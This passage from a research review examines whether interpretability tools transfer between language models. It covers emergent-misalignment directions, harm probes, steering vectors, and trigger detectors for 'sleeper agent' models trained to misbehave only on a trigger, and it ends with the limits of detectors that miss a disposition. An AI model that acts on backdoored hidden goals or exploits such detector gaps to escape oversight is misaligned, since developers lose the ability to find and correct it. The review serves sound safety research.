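The most direct test of whether a finding about a harmful disposition in one model holds in another involves emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo and colleagues studied fine-tuned versions of one chat model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They took the difference between a fine-tuned model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers as a "misalignment direction". Removing this direction from the activations of other fine-tuned versions, including some trained on different data, also suppressed their misaligned answers. The directions from different versions had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

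This is good evidence that the fine-tuned models shared part of a causal basis. But they all started from the same trained weights, so they may have used a direction already present in those weights. They count as one run when used as evidence about other base models.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned three copies of a smaller Qwen model on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations toward that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Three random lists of five heads would have about 0.001 heads in common on average. This is a weak comparison, though, because a head that strongly affects the later layers in one copy will probably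 do so in the others.

Their next experiment is more convincing. They replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's outputs and measured how often the copy gave misaligned answers:

| Fine-tuning data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 percent | 22.9 percent | 33.5 percent |
| Financial | 50.7 percent | 12.5 percent | 55.3 percent |
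| Sports | 41.7 percent | 11.1 percent | 42.6 percent |

They also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another. On average, the moved outputs affected the receiving copy's preference for misaligned answers 0.59 to 1.19 times as much as its own heads did. The heads therefore seem to do similar jobs in the three copies, though both experiments used only nine prompts.

Sharing a base model does not guarantee that fine-tuned models will have similar misalignment directions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared directions from a wider range of fine-tuning data. In one Olmo model, the average similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. The format of the data also mattered. When they rewrote the medical advice as computer code and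 used it to fine-tune a Qwen model, the resulting direction had a similarity of only 0.46 to the one from the original advice.

They then tried to correct the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28 percent. A developer who assumed one direction worked for every fine-tuned version, and so removed the insecure-code direction, would have made this model worse. The experiment covers one pair of models. Removing random directions as well would show whether the harm came from the insecure-code direction in particular.

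The behavior itself may also be less stable than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the length of responses in the training data largely explained why a few aligned examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately. It also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment.

Tools that detect something in a model's activations seem to survive fine-tuning better. A linear probe classifies an input using a weighted sum of the activations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to recognize harmful requests and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model fine-tuned on another model's written reasoning. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the chance that a probe scored a random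 harmful request above a random harmless one changed by at most 0.027 on the main test set and 0.053 on another.

These probes partly detect alarming wording. On the second test set, they flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, and in some cases a classifier that saw only the text did nearly as well as the probe. Any successor model has to represent the words of a request, so this success is weaker evidence that a probe for a hidden goal would still work on a successor.

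The evidence about hidden goals is more limited. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. According to Tsatsos, they reported that directions for detecting the trigger carried over well between sleeper agents with different hidden goals and the same base model, but not between base models.

Steering directions, which are added to a model's activations to change its behavior, can also survive fine-tuning. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took directions that improved mathematical performance and swapped them among the base, chat and mathematics versions of the same models. Most swaps kept a worthwhile part of the improvement.

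### Separately pretrained models

Copying a direction between separately pretrained models doesn't work, because their activations use unrelated coordinates and often differ in dimension. Researchers run both models on the same texts and fit a linear map that predicts the target model's activations from the source model's. They then use the map to translate a direction from the source model to the target.

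Armstrong and colleagues did this with models from 1 to 72 billion weights. One of their tools was a "correctness direction", the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers to 50 questions. To answer a new multiple-choice question, they picked the option furthest along this direction. They counted how much of the improvement from the target's own direction the carried one achieved, so 100 percent means that it did equally well. They also carried a probe that tells positive reviews from negative ones, which takes no account of the target's own labels:

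| Texts used to fit the map | Science questions | Questions about common misconceptions | Accuracy on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 16 percent | 77 percent | 81.7 percent |
| Ordinary questions and unlabeled task examples | 88 percent | 98 percent | 89.6 percent |
| Mathematics problems only | −66 percent | 15 percent | 57.5 percent |

The targets' own probes scored 89.5 percent on the reviews. A direction that changes when models refuse requests depended on the map's data in the same way. Once the map included relevant examples, it made little difference whether the two models came from the same family or were of similar size.

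Armstrong and colleagues explain the pattern with a coverage score, c, which measures how much of a direction lies where the map's training data vary. If the two models' activations correspond linearly on those data, the expected angle θ between the carried direction and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²),

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. For the science questions, c was 0.58 with ordinary questions and 0.83 with task examples. Even in the best case, κ = 1, the formula allows an angle of up to 55° with the first map and 34° with the second. A map whose data never vary along a direction carries it across as zero.

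This is strong evidence that the models encode correctness and sentiment in corresponding ways. It is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, since two models can represent the same thing but compute it differently. The researchers also used these two directions to read the models but not to change them, and they did not test circuits.

Directions for steering a model seem to transfer to other models less well than probes for reading it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) transferred both between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, using maps fitted on neutral text. The probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81 to 91 percent of their above-chance performance, while the steering directions kept 44 to 93 percent of their effect. Steering kept less in 11 of 12 comparisons. But the study covered only three models, nine of the comparisons were inconclusive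 by the researchers' preset criteria, and some of the loss may come from imperfect maps.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, transferred steering directions for single words from one model to another. For each word, they calculated the direction in a middle or late layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. For each of 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Steering with a transferred direction changed the probabilities of other words in much the same pattern as steering with the target model's own direction, with a correlation of 0.78 in the middle layers. The best linear map reached 0.85.

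Some of that agreement comes from the models' final output weights, which assign a score to each word. A map between those weights alone reached 0.68, so the intermediate layers added a modest amount. Directions carried between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text produced only 20 to 23 percent of the effect of the target model's own directions.

For emergent misalignment, the evidence for transfer across model families is negative. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned small models from four families on the same insecure code and counted how many of their answers to 115 non-coding prompts contained code. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction reduced the count by 21 to 51. Directions carried from other families reduced it by 13 to 46 in six of twelve pairs, but random directions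 of the same length reduced it about as much. In the tests within a single model, random directions had almost no effect for three of the four models, so one possible explanation is that the carried directions were longer and disrupted the output whichever way they pointed.

These results may be compatible. Sentiment and correctness are useful for predicting almost any text, which may lead separately pretrained models to encode them in similar ways. Fine-tuning adds the tendency to write insecure code after pretraining, and may do so using whatever representations each model already has. That would also explain why the sleeper-agent directions carried over only within a base model. But Syed's models were small, and a map fitted on more varied prompts might have worked better.

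### Grading the inferences

An inference from one model to another is stronger the more of their training they share, and weaker the more specific the finding. The grades below are for a single well-studied model:

| Target model | It encodes the same information in a corresponding way | The same components produce the behavior | The tool works there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another fine-tuned version of the same base | Strong | Moderate if the fine-tuning data are similar, weak otherwise | Often, without changes |
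| Another seed | Moderate to strong | Weak | Only after finding the counterpart |
| Another size in the same family | Moderate | Weak | Sometimes, with a map |
| Another family | Moderate for common concepts, weak for dispositions added by fine-tuning | Very weak | Sometimes, with a map fitted on relevant examples |

The grades for another seed have the least direct evidence, because none of these transfer experiments compared models that differed only in seed. A map should work at least as well between two such models as between two model families, since they share an architecture and training text. The low grade for components comes from studies like Trott's, in which heads with the same attention pattern appeared in different layers.

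The evidence on model size is mixed. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved directions that change the language of a response from a Gemma model with 2 billion weights to one with 9 billion. The directions worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few results in between, so an average would describe few of them. Trott found that the timing of previous-token attention matched more closely between larger models, which suggests that inferences between two large models may be safer than between two small ones.

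How strongly a finding about one model supports a claim about another family also depends on the architecture. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), a learned map identified the right activations in the target model 45 to 50 percent of the time for three pairs of models with similar designs. But whether the transferred activations could affect the target model's output depended on the architecture.

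If a developer applies a detector built on one model to a new model and finds no sign of a harmful disposition, they have learned very little. The new model may lack the disposition, or it may have it through a different mechanism that the detector misses. To tell these apart, the developer can fine-tune a copy of the new model to have the disposition and check whether the detector responds. Even a response would show only that the detector works on the mechanism this fine-tuning produced.
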